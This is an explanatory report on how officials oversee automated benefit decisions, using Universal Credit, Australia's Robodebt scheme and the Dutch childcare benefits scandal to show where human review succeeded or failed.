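# Human oversight of AI in public administration where auditing capacity is scarce

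## What does it mean for officials to oversee an automated decision?

Governments use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, how much tax or debt a person owes, and who belongs on an official register. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines, by applying rules or a model to data. Some of this software uses artificial intelligence, but much of it does arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand, and several of the best-known failures came from these simpler systems.

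*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper concentrates on intervention before a decision takes effect. Public agencies also approve a system's rules before launch, audit samples of decisions afterwards and hear appeals, and these checks matter more where staff are few.

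### One claim, from form to payment

Software and officials divide the work of running Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. *You reap what you code* (2023), a study by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, follows claims through the system. The claimant enters her circumstances online. Work coaches and case managers hold interviews and manage her account, while officials called decision makers rule on some questions, usually without meeting her.

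A claim can be refused at this early stage, and the fact that an official entered the refusal does not prove that an official weighed the case. Internal instructions told staff to close a claim the day after a missed-appointment task expired, to pick the reason from a menu, and not to wait for a decision maker. The charity argues that missing an interview is not by itself a lawful ground for refusal. About 11% of claims in 2019 ended because the claimant had not booked or attended that interview.

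If the claim succeeds, software does most of the monthly calculation. Each day the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends the tax authority a list of claimants in work and receives the earnings their employers have reported. Just after each monthly assessment period ends, the software removes duplicate reports and totals the earnings. It adds up the claimant's allowances for living costs, children and housing, then subtracts 55p for each pound earned above any work allowance, the sum some claimants can earn before their benefit falls. After deductions for penalties and old debts, it sends the amount to the payment system. Officials still enter some items by hand, such as student income.

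An official can step in, but only after someone notices the error. The regulations let officials set aside the tax authority's figure when it is wrong and use payslips or bank statements instead. When earnings reach the system late, the earlier award becomes an overpayment, and the claimant learns she has a debt. If she disputes it, an official reconsiders the decision, and a tribunal may then hear the case.

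DWP would not call any of this automated decision-making. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, records the department's position that it automates processing steps and leaves decisions to people. That may accurately describe who is legally responsible, but in practice the automated steps determine how much the claimant is paid. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume the process is automatic and supervise it accordingly.

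### Five kinds of system

Fixed rules are instructions that people write in advance, such as those for calculating Universal Credit. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone who has the rules can retrace the steps. Fixed rules are also fast. Child Poverty Action Group says automatic calculation helped DWP process nearly one million claims in a fortnight early in the pandemic.

Data matching compares records held by different bodies to find discrepancies. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses it to choose claimants for interview. A mismatch may mean fraud, a late form or two people with similar names, so it gives an official a reason to ask a question. Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and issued debt notices based on mismatches between tax and benefit records.

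A risk score is a number a model produces to rank cases by how likely they are to contain error or fraud. Agencies score other risks in the same way. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument estimates a person's risk of long-term unemployment using logistic regression, a statistical formula that gives each characteristic a weight. A chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) criticises how little scope Australian caseworkers have to change the band a person is placed in as a result. Caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use similar tools but make the final decision themselves.

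In machine learning, software builds a model by deriving patterns from past cases, and the model's output is often a risk score. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) applies one such model to requests for Universal Credit advances, which support new claimants until their first payment. The department's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, says the software estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an official, who decides. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that officials rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years.

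Because language models produce text, agencies can use them to draft rulings as well as sort cases. Nevada's employment agency has bought a Google tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. Gizmodo reported that the tool retrieves state law and earlier appeal cases to inform its answer, and that an employee then checks the ruling. An agency official told The Nevada Independent that the tool takes five minutes to do work that staff do in three hours on average. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) lists limited staffing as one reason for the project. Disappointing accuracy delayed the launch, which The Nevada Independent still described as weeks away in March 2026.

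### What can go wrong

An isolated mistake affects one case. For example, an adviser told Child Poverty Action Group that an employer had reported a worker's year-to-date pay, £12,723, as a single month's wages. A systemic error is a single fault in a rule, dataset or model that produces the same mistake in many cases.

*Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a systemic error in a fixed rule. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month and could receive at most about £950 in Universal Credit. At the 2020 rates, the first £292 of her earnings did not affect her benefit, and each further pound reduced it by 63p. In an ordinary month she would therefore receive 950 − 0.63 × (472 − 292), or about £837.

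Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When the month ended on a weekend, the money came early and two salaries fell into one assessment period. Her award for that period dropped to 950 − 0.63 × (944 − 292), or about £539. The next period contained no salary, so her award rose to £950. Over the two months she received £1,489 instead of £1,673. The £184 difference is 63% of the £292 allowance, which she could not use in the month without pay.

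An official who rechecked the sum would have confirmed it, because the software was applying the regulations as the department read them. The claimants' lawyers estimated that many thousands of people were in the same position. The court held that the rule was so irrational as to be unlawful. DWP later programmed the system to spot double salaries and create a task for a case manager, but Child Poverty Action Group found a case where the system created no task. The claimant had received two salaries together before, so the software no longer treated this as unusual.

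Errors also differ in who notices them. A wrongful flag marks a correct or eligible case as suspect, and the person concerned soon finds out because a payment stops or a letter arrives demanding documents. When the system misses an error, an overpaid claimant has little reason to report it, and an underpaid claimant may not know about it. A model that looks only for fraud will not find underpayments. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts underpayments caused by official error at £1.2 billion in 2025–26, slightly more than the £1.1 billion in overpayments from the same cause.

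### Four places for human oversight

Officials can catch a bad rule most easily before launch. Lawyers can compare the software with the statute, and testers can run invented claimants through it. The Court of Appeal called the double-salary problem "entirely predictable". Paydays that fall on a weekend are known years ahead, so testing the software against a calendar would have exposed the problem. Checks before launch cannot catch later data errors, such as an employer mistyping a salary, or establish how well a model will recognise kinds of fraud that were absent from its training data.

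In case review, an official examines one decision, before or after it takes effect. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes DWP's Targeted Case Review, in which an agent previews an existing claim, asks for evidence, normally allows two weeks for it, and interviews the claimant by telephone. Such a review can uncover an undeclared partner or a wrong earnings figure. But because the agent sees one file at a time, they may mistake a systemic error for an isolated one. Reviewing only flagged cases also leaves errors in unflagged cases uncorrected.

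The reviewer must be able to override the system by replacing its result with a different one. The European Data Protection Supervisor adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a technical means to intervene, the information needed to judge the result, real freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the role. Without them, an agency has only nominal review, meaning that cases are formally reviewed but the official lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. Polish job centres came close to this between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

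Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer when other evidence should raise doubt, can weaken a review even when the official has time and authority. DWP guards against it by hiding the risk score from the official who handles an advance request and by mixing in randomly chosen requests. Nevada's design gives the employee a finished ruling to approve, and Fortune (2024) reported fears that staff would only glance at such rulings. Checking one carefully means going back to the hearing record, which would take up some of the time the tool saves.

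In a random audit, auditors draw a random sample of cases after the decisions have been made and check each one fully, so that they can project the results to all cases. Unlike a review of flagged cases, a random audit can estimate how many errors the system misses. DWP measures five or six benefits this way each year. In 2025–26 these benefits accounted for 91% of benefit spending, but officials checked only a small part of the payments. The audit corrects errors only for people in the sample, and only after the harm has occurred.

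Looking at many cases together can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single file. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model flagged each group with how often officials then confirmed fraud. The model was more likely to flag some older claimants than those aged 35 to 44, but officials were less likely to confirm fraud among them, which is good evidence of wrongful flags. The model also flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials rejected flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate, so this result is harder to interpret. The department decided to retrain the model.

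An audit also depends on the standard that the auditors apply. When people misdeclare income from other benefits, DWP counts some of the resulting overpayments as claimants' errors, even though its own records show what they receive. The head of the National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that these are official errors. Both sides can agree from the same file on the amount overpaid but disagree about who caused the mistake.

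Appeals bring in the person who knows the facts of the case first-hand, and a court can strike down the rule itself, as Johnson's case showed. But appeals work only for people who notice an error and persist, so a low appeal rate is weak evidence that decisions are right. Child Poverty Action Group explains that a Universal Credit claimant must first ask DWP to reconsider, normally within one month. The charity's article *You reap what you code* (2024), drawn from the same research, adds that officials' gatekeeping can put people off before a decision maker has formally looked again. In Australia, external tribunals corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt debts, according to the chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute.

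### Who checks, and how much they can check

Caseworkers review individual files, and quality teams recheck some of their colleagues' finished work. Internal auditors test whether an agency's controls work as managers believe they do. Ombudsmen investigate complaints about bad administration, and national audit offices examine public accounts and report to parliament. Auditing capacity is the skilled staff time, data access and authority available to all of them for checking decisions and the systems behind them.

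Paying for more reviewers does not ensure that they have the authority and information they need. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) concluded in 2023–24 that it could not recruit enough people for Targeted Case Review alongside its other work, so it hired a contractor, which had about 2,600 full-time equivalent agents on reviews by January 2025. The National Audit Office notes that these agents cannot legally decide entitlement, so they must pass cases that need such a decision back to civil servants. DWP's own staff cannot see everything the department holds about a claimant because its computer systems are not fully connected.

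Outside checkers face tighter limits on data. In its public record of the advances model, DWP withholds the model's architecture and the data behind it. The UK watchdog for EU citizens' rights, the IMA (2026), saw restricted information but could publish only a general assurance that nationality is not a risk factor. Their authority is also limited. Successive heads of the National Audit Office have qualified the department's accounts for 38 consecutive years because of fraud and error, but this formal warning does not oblige anyone to correct a particular claim.

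A shortage of staff limits how many automated decisions officials can properly check. Suppose an agency makes 20,000 decisions a week and a proper check takes 30 minutes. Checking them all would take 10,000 hours a week, which is about 333 officers working 30 productive hours each. Ten officers would have 300 hours, enough to check 600 decisions, or 3%.

Half an hour per case is an optimistic estimate. Agents in Targeted Case Review completed an average of 1.07 cases a day in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office. At that pace, ten officers working five days would finish about 54 of the 20,000 cases, or 0.27%, and checking them all in that time would take more than 3,700 officers. If managers instead told the ten officers to sign off all 20,000 decisions, they would have 54 seconds for each case.

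## How did Robodebt raise unlawful debts for four years?

From September 2016, Australia's Department of Human Services sent about 20,000 letters a week to people whose tax and benefit records did not match. Its officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 such files a year. The department sped up by dropping the step in which an officer found out what the person had earned. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from mid-2015 to November 2019. It combined data matching with fixed rules and used no machine learning.

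### From checking files to averaging income

Human Services paid benefits through a programme called Centrelink. The amount depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks. The tax office's records were less detailed, because employers reported how much they had paid someone over a period that could be a whole financial year.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the official inquiry's report, describes how officers used to handle a mismatch. The department selected the files with the largest discrepancies that were most likely to involve overpayment. An officer checked the file and asked the recipient for an explanation. If that did not resolve the mismatch, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

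In early 2015 officials proposed pursuing 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The government expected the package containing this measure to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of those savings depended on officers doing very little of the work.

Under the new process, software compared the two records and the department wrote to the recipient, asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If they did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the person had earned that average, and treated any excess payment as a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty, deduct the money from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

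Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights while she is off benefit. She then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting zero income and receiving the full payment. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 and gives the whole year as the period. The software divides 26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

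The size of the debt depends on the income test. Under a simple invented rule, in which the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software would cut her entitlement by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, which the penalty raises to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the period, but many people on benefits do not. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, which approved the first class-action settlement, Murphy (2021) pointed out that their work is often casual, part-time or intermittent, and that senior officials should have seen the problem.

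The recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. A person who confirmed that the annual total was correct, as it often was, could trigger averaging without being warned.

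Many people never saw the letters, because they had left the benefit system years before and moved house. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would become the usual outcome. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts using averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system.

### The officer who reviewed Deanna Amato's file

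After widespread bad publicity, Human Services relaunched the process in February 2017 as Employment Income Confirmation. An officer now reviewed cases where the recipient had not replied to a delivered letter. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in the case that ended averaging, describes these reviews.

Deanna Amato worked at a café in 2011–12 and received Austudy, a student benefit, for the last few months of that financial year. The tax office's record showed earnings of A$24,811 for the full year, an average of about A$950 a fortnight. In 2017 Human Services wrote to an address she had left in 2014. One letter came back, but the case went ahead because the post office had recorded an earlier one as delivered.

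On 27 February 2018 an officer calculated a provisional debt and left Amato a telephone message three minutes later. An officer left another message the next morning, and 53 minutes later the department decided to apply the averaged income. The officer had noted checking the file, including Amato's payment history and recorded earnings.

All of this followed the manual, which required officers to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough to support a debt when two attempts to telephone someone failed and the file did not fully explain the discrepancy. Officers could not rely on the fortnightly earnings the person had reported at the time unless they verified them in a conversation with that person. The officer therefore could not use the nearly correct figures in Amato's file. The review was nominal because the officer lacked the necessary information and authority.

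The department demanded A$2,754 from Amato, almost as much as the A$2,882 in Austudy it had paid her for those months. She learned of the debt when the department took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department used its powers to get details of her real earnings from her employer and bank only after she went to court. It then calculated that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

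### Lawyers found the fault before launch

In late 2014 Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Social Services consulted its in-house lawyers, who pointed out that officials were required by law to consider actual fortnightly income and doubted that averaging was consistent with the legislation. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The government therefore had a written warning about the systemic error before the software produced any debts.

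A February 2015 briefing to ministers repeated that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on 20 February and told the departments to develop the proposal. By 3 March, the draft for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March.

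The Royal Commission did not find it credible that the officials believed averaging had been dropped. The draft still included 866,857 reviews, and the expected gross savings had fallen only slightly, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. An honest request for legislation would have meant asking parliament to retrospectively change what people had been entitled to years earlier.

The Royal Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed (Beach 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Testing might still have exposed the fault. Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations in 2014 about advancing the policy without testing (Macdonald 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The department ran a pilot in 2015 but launched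 the full system without properly evaluating it.

### Warnings after launch

By December 2016 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister to explain how averaging produced them. In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, told staff by email that the department was assessing income and calculating debts the same way as before. According to the Canberra Times, a long-serving front-line employee, Ms Taylor, replied that Campbell was being misled.

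Other staff later told the Royal Commission that they and their managers had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023). Those accounts are weaker evidence than Taylor's email because they are anonymous and came years afterwards. However, a public service taskforce found that Campbell had created a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Front-line officers could see the errors but had no power to stop the scheme and depended on managers to act.

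The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, could rule only on individual cases. By 30 May 2017 it had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. One decision, on 8 March 2017, explicitly found the method unlawful, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Human Services corrected the debts in those cases but kept using averaging for other recipients.

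The department should have followed these rulings or appealed against them. An appeal could have led to a decisive judgment on the law, and the department kept the question open by avoiding one. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily find out that someone had already won on the same point. To appeal, they first had to understand a debt notice that did not explain how the debt was calculated.

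Another tribunal ruling, in 2018, led Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered that August, the firm advised that the law did not permit officials to determine entitlement by averaging tax-office income. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman came closer to stopping the scheme. He opened an investigation in January 2017 and asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services gave him new advice from an in-house lawyer that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and told him that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct their figures. This was untrue, because the original plan had already let them do so.

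The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised technical faults but did not address whether averaging had legal authority. He concluded that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". That wording omitted the main defect, which was that the department chose not to collect the information it needed. Officials had deceived him, but he had read the 2014 advice by then, and the Royal Commission also blamed weaknesses in his office's own processes. Ministers cited his report for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. He raised the question of legal authority again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report.

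Two people finally took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, brought by a recipient named Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not prove her debt. Human Services could defend the method and risk a judgment, or recalculate the debt as zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, and also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers.

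He answered in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data. Eight days later the court, with the government's consent, declared Amato's debt invalid.

Most of the damage came after Robodebt's problems had become public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751, or about 81% of the total, under the two later versions of the scheme.

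### What officials knew, and the corruption findings of 2026

When Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. After the Royal Commission released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen, the claimants alleged misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly acts unlawfully and causes harm. Beach considered this claim stronger for the period from 2017 than for 2015. The parties settled, so no court has ruled on it.

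The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates public officials. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March 2026, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were helping to prepare the Cabinet submission.
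- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation.

It found that the other four, Scott Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, Annette Musolino and Catherine Halbert, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. That is a narrower question than whether they had done their jobs properly. The public service taskforce, which applied a code of conduct, found 97 breaches by 12 current and former officials, and Campbell was responsible for 12 of them.

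The corruption commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial. The commission also made no recommendations, saying that the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on budget submissions and dealing with the Ombudsman.

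### Would more reviewers have helped?

The online system worked so badly that Human Services brought in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. From 2017, officers were examining files like Amato's, but the department kept averaging income.

Extra reviewers could have caught some of the system's other faults. The software sometimes counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms, and it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. But in Amato's case, a reviewer who followed the manual would have confirmed the averaged debt, and so would a second reviewer checking the first.

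Under the old process, reviewers could require employers to supply pay records, which would have prevented many of the false debts. That kind of check reduced Amato's debt from A$2,754 to A$1.48. But at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, the roughly 1.15 million reviews Robodebt opened would have taken 57 years. Finishing them in four would have required about 14 times the old capacity.

This would probably not have been worth the money. The old reviews had already covered the most suspicious files from each year, and the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably recovered most of the overpaid money. Some of the remaining debts may have been smaller than the cost of collecting them. A department without the staff to investigate a discrepancy could lawfully have left it alone.

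The shortage of reviewers therefore helps explain why automation appealed to the government, but not why an unlawful rule lasted so long. Finding the fault took very little auditing capacity. A few in-house lawyers identified it in 2014, and tribunal members repeatedly did so while seeing only one case at a time. They lacked the authority to halt the scheme, and the officials and ministers who had it ignored the warnings or, in some cases, concealed them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed, among other remedies, a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

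### Debts, refunds and settlements

The two Federal Court judgments give the main figures.

| | Amount | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully asserted | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 | Murphy |
| Money recovered on those debts | About A$751 million | About 381,000 | Murphy |
| 2021 settlement | A$112 million, including legal costs | About 394,000 eligible for compensation | Murphy |
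| 2025 settlement, approved in June 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million | About 116,000 registered | Beach |

The first two amounts overlap because the money recovered was part of the debts asserted. In 2020 the government promised to refund what people had paid and cancel the rest. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, at A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in debts written off.

The class action included about 648,000 people, some of whom had never had an averaged debt. About 202,000 received nothing from the 2021 settlement, mostly because the department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements or other information they supplied. The payments to the others mainly reflected interest on money the government had held.

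The 2025 settlement is in addition to that one and provides up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration. A litigation funder receives A$35 million of the compensation. People who repaid an averaged debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750, while those who repaid nothing can claim A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The last payments are due by July 2028.

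The net cost has to be pieced together from separate figures. The refunds cancelled the income from averaged debts, and the two settlements may cost a further A$660.5 million. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, puts the inquiry's budget at about A$30 million. The settlements and inquiry would therefore cost roughly A$690 million. That total excludes the cost of running the scheme, tracing the people to be refunded and paying the government's own lawyers. It also doesn't subtract the money the government kept from debts it had properly established with payslips and bank records. The measure was meant to provide most of a A$1.7 billion saving.

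## Why did human checks not stop the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

During the 2010s, Dutch tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as benefit fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay all their childcare support. Unlike Robodebt, this case involved a machine-learning model, which scored applications for risk from April 2013 to November 2019. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. They had more freedom than the officer who handled Deanna Amato's file in Australia. They could ask for evidence and clear the parent, and in more than a third of the childcare cases the model selected, they left the benefit unchanged or raised it.

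### Paid in advance, settled later

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of what they pay a registered childcare provider. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the state's share at up to 96% for families on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. Toeslagen, then the benefits division of the tax authority, pays the money. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated, according to its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

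Toeslagen pays first and checks later. A parent can apply before she knows her income or childcare hours for the year, and Toeslagen has eight weeks to start paying. After the year ends, it calculates the final amount and reclaims any excess.

Suppose a provider charges €10,000 for the year and the state covers 96%. The parent receives €9,600 in advance and must pay the other €400 herself, but she pays only €300. If officials counted the €9,900 that the provider received, her benefit would be 0.96 × 9,900, or €9,504, and she would have to repay €96.

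Until October 2019 she could instead have owed the full €9,600. The junior finance minister told parliament in December 2021 that officials had applied the law strictly, treating the whole claim as invalid if information was missing or the parent had left a small part of her contribution unpaid (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Amnesty International adds that a missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result.

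According to Amnesty International, when Toeslagen suspected fraud and a parent owed more than €3,000, it assumed "intent or gross negligence" without checking. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments. In the example, a debt of €96 is far below that threshold, but the strict reading puts the same parent well above it.

### From old case files to a monthly ranking

Toeslagen's staff built the risk classification model in 2013 for childcare and housing benefit. A November letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) describes how it worked. Staff supplied thousands of applications that officials had already reviewed and found correct or incorrect, and the software searched for characteristics that distinguished the two groups. Over the years, staff added more reviewed cases, including some chosen at random.

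Analysts proposed the characteristics, called indicators, and the software calculated how much weight each should have. There were several dozen indicators, including income, existing benefit debts, number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. The software also set cut-off points. For example, if errors were more common among families living over 10 kilometres from their provider, a distance above 10 kilometres would raise the score.

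A small parental contribution often raised an application's score a great deal, because officials had found more errors in such applications. The benefit formula sets the smallest contributions for the poorest families, so this indicator partly measured poverty.

Each month, before payments went out, the software gave every draft award a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Toeslagen removed some cases, such as those with an objection already in progress, and sent officials as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time to review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes this as the top 100, but officials received 26,054 childcare selections between the start of 2014 and November 2019, or about 367 a month.

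Being selected for review could itself cause hardship. New applicants received nothing until the review ended, sometimes several months later. Existing recipients kept their old payment but had to wait for any increase.

### Dutch citizenship as a risk indicator

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a "no" raised the risk score. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Staff included the indicator partly because they had seen more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. They were also reacting to the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

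Nationality has some legal relevance, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it gave parents a higher score for not being Dutch even if they were entitled to the benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful because Toeslagen could have used less intrusive data, and discriminatory because it had no objective justification. Amnesty International goes further and calls it racial profiling.

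Toeslagen stopped using the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors, and for housing benefit after April 2019. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, still carried some of the same information. It showed roughly how long the person had been in the country, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) later acknowledged that this was linked to nationality.

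Officials reviewed a disproportionate number of single people, poor people and people without Dutch nationality. According to *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to the 2022 letter, 23% of the selected applicants had a partner, compared with 86% of applicants overall. The disparity doesn't establish how many applicants were wrongly flagged. Low-income families receive larger benefits, so their mistakes can involve more money. Toeslagen also says it can no longer reconstruct the selections.

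### What the official knew and could decide

The reviewing official did not see the risk score or the reason for the selection. The data protection authority and Amnesty International report that officials could not see which indicators had produced a score, and the junior minister's November 2021 letter confirms that Toeslagen also hid the score itself.

Hiding a score from the official reviewing a case can guard against automation bias, as in Britain's checks on Universal Credit advances. But the Dutch official also could not tell a parent what had raised doubts about her application, or notice that her citizenship had contributed. Amnesty International describes parents who asked what was wrong and received no answer.

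Officials could phone parents, demand documents or invite them to a counter, and then approve, raise, reduce or stop the benefit. They could also label parents fraudsters. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which Toeslagen published in January 2024, gives the results of these manual reviews for childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019.

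| Result of the review | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit reduced | 6,155 | 24% |
| Benefit unchanged | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit increased | 1,813 | 7% |

Officials left 30% of benefits unchanged and raised another 7%, so they did not simply approve the computer's suspicions. The remaining 63% is a poor measure of how often the model was right, because an official could stop a benefit over a missing document even if the parent was entitled to the money. Officials sent letters requesting evidence in 18,306 cases, and in 7,946 of them no documents came back. Toeslagen also lost some of the documents that parents did send.

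Officials often sent no reminder when the evidence they had requested was missing or incomplete. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), Toeslagen examined 600 childcare files that the model had selected. Officials had requested evidence in 448 of them. They received an incomplete reply or none in 221 cases, but sent reminders in only 71 of those. Without a reminder, the next step was to reduce or stop the benefit.

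The study compared these files with 600 others that Toeslagen had selected because the benefit was large. Officials sent reminders even less often in those files, after 14 of 197 incomplete or missing replies. Overall, the study found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly than other cases they checked.

Toeslagen examined its own conduct, although two professors supervised the work. Its staff recorded the steps officials took but did not judge whether the decisions were correct. The housing benefit comparison also failed because the comparison group was unsuitable. Even so, the childcare files are good evidence that parents faced harsh reviews with or without the model.

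### How much came from the algorithm?

Some accounts give the software a much larger role. A case summary from the University of Antwerp claims that when the algorithm flagged people, Toeslagen stopped their payments without any human assessment. The government's letters contradict this. The government is an interested party, but the data protection authority inspected Toeslagen's systems, interviewed staff, and also found that officials reviewed the selected applications.

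The dates also suggest that the model was not the only cause. Amnesty International traces the government's harsher approach to childcare benefit fraud to 2011, two years before the model began. The model scored only provisional awards, so it did not select parents for checks after the year had ended. From 2013, it is harder to use dates to separate the effects of the model from those of the strict reading of the law, because the two ended within about a month of each other.

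Judging by case numbers, the model selected no more than about 23% of recognised victims. It selected 20,022 people for a childcare benefit review between 2014 and 2019, and by January 2024 the redress agency had recognised 4,451 of them as victims, some only provisionally. Amnesty International reports that 19,000 parents had received compensation by June 2021. The 23% is 4,451 divided by 19,000, so the share is smaller if the total has grown since then.

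This estimate leaves out 2013, for which Toeslagen's data are incomplete. It also measures only overlap, because a parent the model selected may have been harmed in a different check. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* similarly describes risk profiling as one of many errors and says the number of people the model harmed is unknown.

Other parents came under review through group fraud investigations. From 2013 a joint team known as CAF looked for people who organised benefit fraud on behalf of others, and it often suspected childcare organisations. Toeslagen could then review the parents who used those organisations. In one investigation, a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. They found these applicants with a database search, which needs no machine learning. The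 data protection authority ruled that using nationality to look for organised fraud was also discriminatory.

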